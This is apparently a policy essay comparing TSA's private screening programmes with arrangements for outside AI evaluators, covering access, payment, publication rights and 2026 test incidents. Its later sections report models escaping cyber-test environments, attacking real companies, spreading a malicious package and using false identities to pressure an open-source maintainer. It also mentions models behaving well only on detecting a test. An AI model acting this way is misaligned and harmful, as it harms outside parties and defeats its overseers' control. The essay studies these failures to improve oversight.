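In May 2026 TSA announced a different kind of expansion, called TSA Gold+. Michigan Public's *TSA's new 'Gold+' program looks to increase private security screening at airports* (2026) describes it as an update to the SPP that would have given private companies a much larger role. Aviation Week's *TSA Pushes Airports To Opt In To Privatized Security Screening* reports that TSA planned to start with four airports and leave existing SPP airports unchanged.

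Under Gold+, companies would have employed the screeners and also bought, operated and maintained the screening equipment. TSA would have kept its oversight role, and Vasile (2026) reported in *TSA Scraps 'Gold+'* that companies would have had to use approved equipment and meet TSA's standards. TSA hoped the arrangement would bring new technology into use and let each airport have a system suited to its needs.

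The most immediate argument for private screening was that it could continue without disruption during government shutdowns. TSA officers had worked without pay during a funding lapse earlier in the year, and some TSA airports had long queues. At a hearing in April, a senior TSA official, Ha Nguyen McNeill, suggested private screening as a way to avoid such disruption, according to the travel site TripInfo. Turtz (2026), in *SPP and TSA-operated US airport security wait times*, cited a March CNN report that the 20 privately screened airports did not have such queues.

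This evidence supports the argument, but not conclusively. Many of the 20 airports are small and seldom have long queues anyway. San Francisco is a better example because it is large. Contracted screeners also ultimately depend on federal money. A company can pay them during a short lapse if the government has already committed the funds or the company has cash available, but perhaps not indefinitely.

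Congress could also pass a law protecting federal screeners' pay during shutdowns without changing their employer. On 27 March, President Trump ordered federal funds redirected to pay airport security workers, but an emergency order is less dependable than a law. If pay during shutdowns is the main concern, a law would fix it more directly than private screening would.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Andy Kim Warns Against Trump Aim to Privatize Airport Security Screening*, Kim, a Democrat, focused on the equipment. He said GAO had found that TSA was struggling to keep its machines meeting detection requirements throughout their working lives, and he argued that having companies buy and maintain them would weaken TSA's control further.

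A supporter could reply that TSA's poor record is a reason to let someone else try. TSA could specify what a machine must detect, test it without warning, and withhold payment if it failed. That could work well if TSA kept engineers who understood the machines and could set the tests. Without those engineers, TSA would learn that the scanners' detection rate was falling only if the company chose to report it.

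Moving the equipment would also make companies harder to replace. At San Francisco, VMD can hire Covenant's screeners and take over the same lanes. If Covenant owned the scanners, TSA would also have to buy them, lease them or install new ones before the lanes could open. Covenant could ask a high price because TSA would have few alternatives. A contract that gave TSA the right to buy the machines at a price fixed in advance would remove much of this advantage.

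A company would also want a longer contract before investing in expensive machines. TSA's website described Gold+ as a source of long-term partnerships, according to TripInfo. Longer contracts give companies more future profit to lose, which strengthens the threat of dismissal in the formula. But they give rivals fewer chances to take over, and a rival that wins nothing for ten years may leave the business.

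The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), the union for about 47,000 TSA officers, said Gold+ would undermine security and threaten its members' jobs. In August it sued TSA for records about how the agency had developed the plan. The union's interest in federal employment does not make its security argument wrong, but the published comparisons of federal and private screeners give that argument little support. Its complaint about secrecy was stronger, since TSA was asking airports to commit to a programme still in development.

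In July, David Cummins, the president's nominee to lead TSA, tried to reassure the workforce by calling the existing SPP "pro-worker" and promising to help workers, according to the Associated Press' *Trump's pick to lead TSA calls private airport screening program 'pro-worker'* (2026). The law protects contracted screeners' pay and benefits, but a TSA officer who moved to a private company would lose federal employment.

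Airports were interested but cautious. CBS News' *Tampa, Charleston and Des Moines airports join new TSA privatized security initiative* listed three participants in July. Vasile found that Tampa and Charleston had opted in, while Des Moines said only that it was "exploring participation". Tampa said that opting in had let it examine the requirements in detail, and on 24 August it announced that it would keep TSA officers. Its chief executive did not identify a particular flaw in the programme and still praised its potential for resilience and innovation.

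TSA dropped Gold+ a few hours later, before any airport had switched to it. It announced the decision as part of Horizon 25, a new strategy from Cummins, who by then was running the agency, and gave no reason. AFGE's campaign and Tampa's withdrawal may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone does not prove that, and TSA had probably prepared the strategy before Tampa's announcement.

TSA said an "evolved Screening Partnership Program" would replace Gold+. It did not explain how this would differ from the current program or whether companies would buy equipment. ExecutiveGov reported that, even without Gold+, Horizon 25 still aimed to expand the private sector's role in screening, and that Cummins planned to bring TSA staff together in September to work on the strategy's main initiatives.

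The size of TSA's recent contracts suggests that it wants to be able to expand. TSA seems to have given at least two companies room for much more work, without promising it to either. SFGATE reported that VMD had agreed with TSA to raise its contract limit to $5 billion, and Covenant's limit is $5.3 billion. SFGATE took VMD's increase as a sign that the government had a preferred company, but Covenant's higher limit makes that doubtful.

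For now, the existing SPP continues at 20 airports. If TSA keeps the machines under the new version, it will be able to change companies much as it is doing at San Francisco. If the new version moves them to the contractors, TSA will need to settle the terms for getting them back before the first company buys a scanner.

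## Who outside AI evaluators answer to

TSA chooses the companies that staff SPP checkpoints, and the passengers whose bags they search have no say in the choice. An outside AI evaluator, by contrast, usually depends on the company it examines, which may choose the evaluator, decide what it can see, and read its report first. This resembles the system before 2001, when airlines hired the screening companies whose searches could delay their flights. A government that wants to rely on outside evaluators therefore needs to know who else can influence them.

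### What an evaluation team does

An evaluation team tries to find out what an AI model can do, how it behaves, and whether the developer's safeguards work. To test capability, the team might give the model long programming tasks and record how many it completes. To test safeguards, the team tries to get round them, for example by persuading the model to explain how to make a weapon. It may also look for misalignment, behaviour the developer did not intend, such as deceiving users or cheating on a task. Some teams also judge whether the evidence in the developer's safety reports supports the conclusions.

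An evaluator's results depend heavily on its access to the model. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but only in the form that customers get. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) had more access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the finished model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails, which would show what someone could do with the model after defeating its safeguards. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. This text sometimes shows that a model behaved well only because it had detected the test.

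Evaluators can learn more from checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, because they may show when an unwanted behavior first appeared. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for release. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wants more than this and wrote in October that evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

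Access is of limited use to outside evaluators if they don't have enough time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Developers have good reason to be careful about access, since rivals and thieves would value it too. In a post on confidentiality, METR (2026) says it gives each unreleased model an animal codename and lets only the people working on an evaluation see the model's output. Even so, METR's *Updates* report two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

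### Four ways to arrange an evaluation

Some governments employ their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Each government can tell its testers what to examine. But neither institute has a general legal power to make a developer hand over a model, so both rely on agreements with the companies. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK institute in October 2023, he argued that developers should not mark their own homework. Government testers can use classified knowledge, such as intelligence about weapons, that a private evaluator would rarely see.

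The European Union can compel developers to give access to their models. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to show that it complies with the law, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf, and it may demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

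The AI Office also buys outside expertise, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. Most of the work concerned particular dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Supporters can argue that this combines public authority with private skill, since the Commission does not need to employ a specialist in every danger. This arrangement resembles the SPP more closely than the others do, because the contractor works for the government and the party under examination cannot refuse.

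Most outside testing so far has been at the developer's invitation. OpenAI argues in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that third-party assessments confirm its safety claims, protect against blind spots and make its work more transparent. These benefits are plausible, and the arrangement is quick because it needs no legislation. But a developer can stop inviting an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

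Legislators can address this by requiring audits or regulating the auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of powerful models to hire an independent auditor. California's AB 1405 sets up a state register on which auditors enrol and a way for people to report misconduct. Each approach covers a weakness in the other, since a developer that must have an audit may look for a lenient auditor, and a register of good auditors achieves little if no developer has to hire one.

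Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* cites some experts who argue that without agreed standards and laws, the companies building the most powerful models could dictate how outsiders examine them. A legal duty need not change who pays the evaluators, though. Listed companies generally choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, and the law uses professional rules and the threat of punishment to try to keep those firms honest.

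| Arrangement | Who hires | Who pays | Who grants access | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute with its own staff | The government | The government | The developer, by agreement | The government, and usually the developer |
| Experts or contractors appointed by a government | The government | The government | The developer, under legal compulsion in the EU | The government |
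| Evaluators invited by the developer | The developer | The developer, or the evaluator's donors | The developer | The developer, and the public within agreed limits |
| Auditors under a legal duty | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | The developer, because it needs the audit | Whoever the law names |

One organisation can work under several of these arrangements. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, developed evaluations under contract to the UK institute and also tested an OpenAI service before its release. Such overlap may be hard to avoid while so few people have the necessary skills. But the EU's Act requires the experts appointed by the Commission to be independent of AI providers. If the Commission interpreted this strictly, it might exclude many of the people who know the models best.

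### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers host embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff. Reuters reported that he wanted them to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic, and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

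Anthropic compared embedded evaluators to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits the evaluators' access but not their authority, because a bank inspector works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices. An embedded evaluator can only report a problem and hope that the developer, the public or a government acts on it.

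President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and engage an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess both. An independent committee of its board is then to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

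*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves. The four layers do not name a government body to receive the auditors' reports. A company could therefore comply fully while the government learned from its auditor only the findings the company chose to publish. The accord does say it "may make sense" to put these steps into law as the technology develops.

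### What Anthropic and OpenAI have put in place

Two people familiar with the negotiations over the pledges told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would take what they learned to a rival. One proposal was to have company staff watch the embedded teams. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports.

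Anthropic's terms for METR became public ten days later. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

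METR's terms are the most generous of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. In the lowest tier, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Anthropic told Reuters that it wanted approval over new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models worked and the two sides built a relationship. This is a reasonable precaution against mistakes, but newcomers who want to reach a higher tier also have a reason not to offend Anthropic.

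On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord.

The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December judging the quality of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board.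 Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

The committee will receive the complete findings, but the agreement prevents Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a considerable gap, because a developer's most capable model may well be unreleased. The committee's members may use the information well, but they belong to the organisation being assessed. As at San Francisco's airport, it matters who in an organisation knows about a problem.

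Apollo Research will send a larger team of six people to work at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

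| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of internal risk teams, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves the staff in advance, though Apollo can ask for others | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available |
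| Removal of material | Narrow categories only | Confidential information | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Right to discuss removals | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR's first assignment at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assignment was less than METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope.

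Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI find and correct problems during training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful to OpenAI, but it would be a mistake to count it as a check on the company.

These agreements fall short of the employee-like access Altman pledged, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for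 embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

The rule about employees probably does more harm than the missing messages. Insiders who chose to speak exposed the tip-offs at San Francisco and Jackson. An OpenAI employee who knew of something similar might hesitate to speak if the company had to know about the conversation first. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence does not settle it, but other employees may be more cautious whichever side is right.

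Still, short visits can be productive. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and METR reported in March that the employee had found several new weaknesses. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, after three weeks' work with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research. Both developers let METR publish an account of the work. A team that starts with a specific question and the right tools may therefore find a lot in six weeks, even if it would miss problems nobody thought to ask about.

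### Who pays, and what an evaluator could lose

Payment is the most obvious way for a developer to influence an evaluator. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose much more than an evaluation fee if it embarrassed Anthropic. In the background-check case, USIS employees who reviewed their own company's files had a similar conflict.

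Other evaluators refuse payment. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no payment for this work, though developers supply access and tokens, the units they use to measure model usage. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Transluce is also taking no fee for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks.

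An evaluator that refuses a fee still depends on the developer for access, without which it has little to report. It may soften its criticism to be invited back. The record so far is somewhat reassuring. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and said that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought the staff survey behind the report had too small a sample and provided little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the best access of any evaluator. The criticism evidently did not ruin the relationship, though METR's reputation may give it protection that a smaller group would lack.

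Relying on donations also limits how widely outside evaluation can spread. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needed "a viable business model". If every large developer needs continuous evaluation, charities probably cannot pay for all of it. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a government or an independent board could choose the evaluators. No developer could then reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

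### Control against independence

A government has good reasons to want evaluators to follow its protocol. If each team designs its own tests, it is hard to compare two models, and a developer can choose the team whose tests its model is likely to pass. A protocol also lets the government notice when an evaluator has skipped something. TSA gets the same advantages from its standard operating procedures.

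Close control has greater disadvantages for AI evaluation than for checkpoint screening. TSA knows broadly what a screener should look for, while an evaluator is often looking for behaviour that nobody has yet described, so Aghion and Tirole's warning that close control discourages initiative applies more strongly to evaluators. A fixed list of tests would also help developers prepare for those tests. A government could avoid much of this by requiring a common set of tests and leaving evaluators part of their time for their own investigations.

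Government control over evaluators' findings is more dangerous than control over their tests. A government may need an honest report on a model it already uses, or on an industry it has promised to support. CNBC reported that Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would largely leave them alone. Evaluators fully directed by his administration would find it awkward to report that self-policing had failed. The UK institute and CAISI have a milder version of this problem, since both belong to departments that also promote their country's technology industry.

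American airport screening shows that a government can partly solve this by dividing its powers. TSA writes the procedures, but the department's Inspector General and GAO can test whether they work, and TSA cannot order either to report success. But the department could still keep its Inspector General's 2025 finding from TSA's leadership. GAO is more independent of the agencies it examines because it answers to Congress.

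An evaluator who answers to the developer has a different weakness. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a serious problem, and that a team with good access would find it 70 per cent of the time. If the team can publish whatever it finds and reports nothing wrong, the chance of a problem falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7 per cent.

If the developer can secretly block half of the bad findings, the public will learn of a problem only 35 per cent of the time. The same clean report then lowers the chance of a problem only to 14 per cent. Restricting access so that the team finds half as many problems has the same effect. Control over publication therefore makes clean reports less convincing as well as hiding bad findings, so a developer with a safe model loses by insisting on it.

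The right to disclose redactions helps because, if the developer must leave a visible note whenever it removes something, a clean report without a note is as convincing as one that nobody could censor. A note may be only weak evidence of a bad finding, though. For example, the developer might remove half of the bad findings, but also remove harmless trade secrets from 30 per cent of the reports with no bad findings.

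| What the public sees | Chance of a serious problem |
|---|---|
| No report | 20% |
| Clean report from a team free to publish | 7% |
| Clean report when the developer secretly blocks half of the bad findings | 14% |
| Clean report from a team with half the chance of finding a problem | 14% |
| Report with no bad findings, but with a note that the developer removed something | 27% |

A reader who sees the note should be only slightly more worried than one who has seen no report. If the developer removed harmless material less often, a note would be a much stronger warning. Anthropic's narrow categories are therefore better than OpenAI's right to request the removal of any "non-public information", which could cover almost everything an embedded team learns. A government could improve on both by receiving the unredacted report under a duty of secrecy, so that developers would keep their trade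 secrets.

### The evaluators' own standards

Evaluators have begun to say which conditions they consider acceptable. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions at OpenAI, including what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

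Accenture's role at Anthropic appears to fail the open letter's test. OpenAI's terms for Apollo fall short of METR's proposal on private interviews, because OpenAI approves the employees and has to confirm much of what they say. FPS had the same weakness when it let a guard company choose which of the company's files FPS would review. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so the company accepts that an evaluator's other interests matter. Its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also recommends ways to design valid tests, but a well-designed test can still mislead if the developer decides who runs it and what they may say.

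Evaluators also have a stake in these rules. A ban on other business with developers would exclude large consulting firms and favour nonprofits with generous donors, including some that support the standards. The ban is still sensible because it addresses a real conflict of interest, but a government adopting it would need to check that enough qualified teams remained. Anthropic (2023) raised the skills problem early, saying in a submission to the US government that third-party auditors should be technically literate, with deep machine-learning experience in at least some cases, and able to protect valuable intellectual property.

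The proposed standards also focus on independence from the developer, but an evaluator could meet every independence requirement and still do careless work. The standards cover less of what an evaluator owes a government that relies on its work, such as whether it must report a dangerous finding immediately, keep records that an official can inspect, or let someone repeat its tests.

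## Applying these controls to AI evaluation work

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests that should have stayed inside a simulation. All four had used the same outside evaluator, Irregular, a security company with offices in Israel and the United States. The main cause was an internet connection that should have been closed. One practical way to judge each screening control is to ask whether it would have closed that connection or revealed that it was open.

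### One open connection and four developers

Irregular's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. To measure everything the model can do, developers switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking, which leaves the test environment as the main protection for everyone outside it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Irregular's environment had a live internet connection, although Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they had none. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one scenario, Irregular had chosen a fictional target whose name matched a real company's website. Models that had trouble reaching the simulated target found the real company and attacked it. In another,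 a model published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems ran it.

It is unclear which company was supposed to check the connection. Anthropic said that both could have tested every route to the internet beforehand, and that either could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that its security work earlier in the year had missed "third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Irregular was also working quickly. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that a job usually involves thousands of simulations and typically takes 48 to 72 hours.

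The discovery began with OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its agents had escaped from one of its own tests and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its past tests two days later, found three incidents among 141,006 runs, and told Irregular on 27 July. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case, according to OpenAI (2026). In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its search had missed.

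Meta confirmed its case to Fortune (2026) only after The Information had reported it. Google took longer to confirm its own case. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, and that Google confirmed this in September after an article in The Wall Street Journal.

| Developer | When its models broke in | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
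|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Its own searches in July and August | 30 July and 9 September |
| OpenAI | Not stated | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated | Probably from Irregular in late July | Early August, after a press report |
| Google | May | Probably from Irregular in late July | 18 September, after a press report |

The entries for Meta and Google rely on Irregular's statement, in ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), that it told all the affected developers in late July. Google said it did not need to announce the incidents, because its safety checks had worked and Gemini had stopped in each case before doing further damage. But Gemini had already used passwords to enter other people's systems. The test environment had failed by then, and the harm was limited because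 the model itself stopped.

Google's security engineering chief, Heather Adkins, said in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* that the three companies had been informed. Telling them was more urgent than telling the public, since the companies might not have noticed the intrusions. The two companies that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had not noticed.

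Irregular published its report in August and said it had waited until all the relevant customers had commented publicly. Google had not yet commented, so a reader would reasonably have concluded that only three developers were involved. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* pointed out that the report gave no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," objecting that it also lacked dates, the names of the people responsible for the changes, and criteria for checking those changes.

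Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests and will restore access only when it has a new way to contain them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). It has also promised more manual review, an internal team to challenge its security assumptions, and a white paper on best practice. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, internet access, and the conditions for stopping a test.

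### The UK institute's July runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar failure with its own staff in charge. From 25 to 28 July, it tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and disabled the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

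Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

AISI's security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Later that day it disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute published its account a week later.

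AISI was therefore much quicker than Irregular and the developers, who took months to find some of their incidents. But AISI was alerted by a general alm on its systems, and nobody had built a monitor for this evaluation. If the model had not used Tor, AISI might well have taken longer to notice. AISI was also looking for a more common event. Models went out of bounds in about 8 per cent of its runs, while Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. So the comparison doesn't show that public employees are better at supervising tests.

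AISI's staff also made some of the same mistakes. They misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, which made the task wrongly appear unsolvable within its intended scope. AISI already had fine-grained network controls on all its other evaluations, but not on this one. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

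Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, distinguished the accidental connection at Irregular from AISI's deliberate one, but said, "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored." The two views are compatible, since a test can need both internet access and someone to watch how the model uses it.

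Later analysis suggests that the model mattered as well as the setup. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models. A setup that had been fairly safe with one model could therefore be dangerous with the next. This is a serious problem for evaluators, who often have to choose precautions before they know what the model will do. X-ray operators don't face this problem because a bag does not act on its own or contact people outside the airport.

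### Official names and accreditation

A government could give approved evaluation teams an official title, much as CATSA gives contracted screeners its uniform. The title would probably mainly affect the teams' access. AISI says it can switch off developers' filters because it is a "trusted testing partner", and a private team with a government title might get similar treatment. The title would not show whether the team had closed an internet connection.

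An official name may still make an organisation more open about its failures. AISI named the models, counted their actions and committed to an independent review, while Irregular gave no total. This fits the argument that an agency has more reason to deal with mistakes when its name is on the work. But AISI had no paying customers to protect and answers to ministers, so its openness may have had little to do with the name.

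Accreditation would test the people who do evaluations rather than just put them on an approved list. California plans to register auditors, but registration need not require an examination. Irregular would probably have qualified for almost any list based on reputation, because four leading developers had chosen it.

A practical examination would be more useful. An examiner could give a team a test network with a hidden route to the internet and see whether the team found it before starting. The examiner could also plant a name that matched a real website. This would show what the team can do when it knows someone is checking. Like the annual tests for screeners, it would show little about whether the team checks its network on an ordinary job with a 48-hour deadline.

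It would be harder to accredit a team's skill in finding unknown faults in a model. A screening instructor knows whether a practice bag contains a knife, but an examiner who gives an evaluation team a new model doesn't know all its faults, so the examiner cannot say how many the team missed.

### Written protocols

Anthropic has gone furthest in writing rules for evaluators. In August it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and it resumed outside tests on that basis. Several of these practices address failures in these incidents.

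| Practice | Problem it might have prevented |
|---|---|
| Verify before each evaluation that the environment has no internet connection | The open connection at Irregular |
| Confirm that the model can solve the task within the rules | Models that looked elsewhere when they could not reach the target |
| State the limits as instructions, such as "do not use the internet" | Models that treated real websites as simulated because the prompt said there was no internet |
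| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously | Attacks that lasted for hours before anyone noticed |

Before the real test, evaluators must also let the model try to escape the environment under close supervision. This resembles sending a tester through a checkpoint before it opens.

Most of these practices suit a written procedure. Whether a machine can reach the internet has a definite answer that a second person can check. In Semafor's article, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called it a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing company Gray Swan, thought the field probably needed new best practices. Mittelsteadt seems right about Irregular's connection. Fredrikson's point applies better to AISI's runs, where the connection was intentional and the difficulty was deciding what a model could safely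 do with it.

A written protocol is much less helpful when a team is looking for faults that nobody has listed. Anthropic said it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It added that test to its list after the incidents. A protocol can now require every team to run the test, but it could not have done so in June because the test was not yet on the list.

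Protocols for AI evaluation also go out of date quickly. AISI's decision to allow internet access was reasonable with weaker models but became unsafe with stronger ones. A government could give each permission an expiry date or require a new decision whenever the model changes.

Anthropic's practices presumably apply to government institutes that test its unreleased models, so a company is setting rules for the public body that examines it, which reverses the usual direction of control. Anthropic has good reason to do this, because its models caused the trouble. But a developer that writes the safety rules could also use them to refuse an awkward test. A government could prevent that by adopting the rules itself, after taking advice from developers, and letting someone else decide disputes.

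An evaluator's commitment to run a check is only formal control. It becomes substantive when someone outside the team can see whether the check took place. For example, the environment could record an attempted connection before every run and start the model only if the attempt fails.

### Watching a test as it runs

TSA's technical monitor walks through a checkpoint and watches screeners work. There seems to be no public record of a government stationing an official inside an AI evaluation company. OpenAI and Anthropic have let outsiders work on their premises, but mostly to examine the developers themselves.

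An official who only watched would see very little. Suppose a job has 2,000 five-hour runs and the customer wants the results in three days. Watching the runs one at a time would take 1,250 eight-hour shifts. Checking a sample could miss serious incidents, which may be very rare. In Anthropic's first search, six of the 141,006 runs involved break-ins to real systems. A random sample of 1 per cent would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them, and even a 10 per cent sample would have missed all six more often than not.

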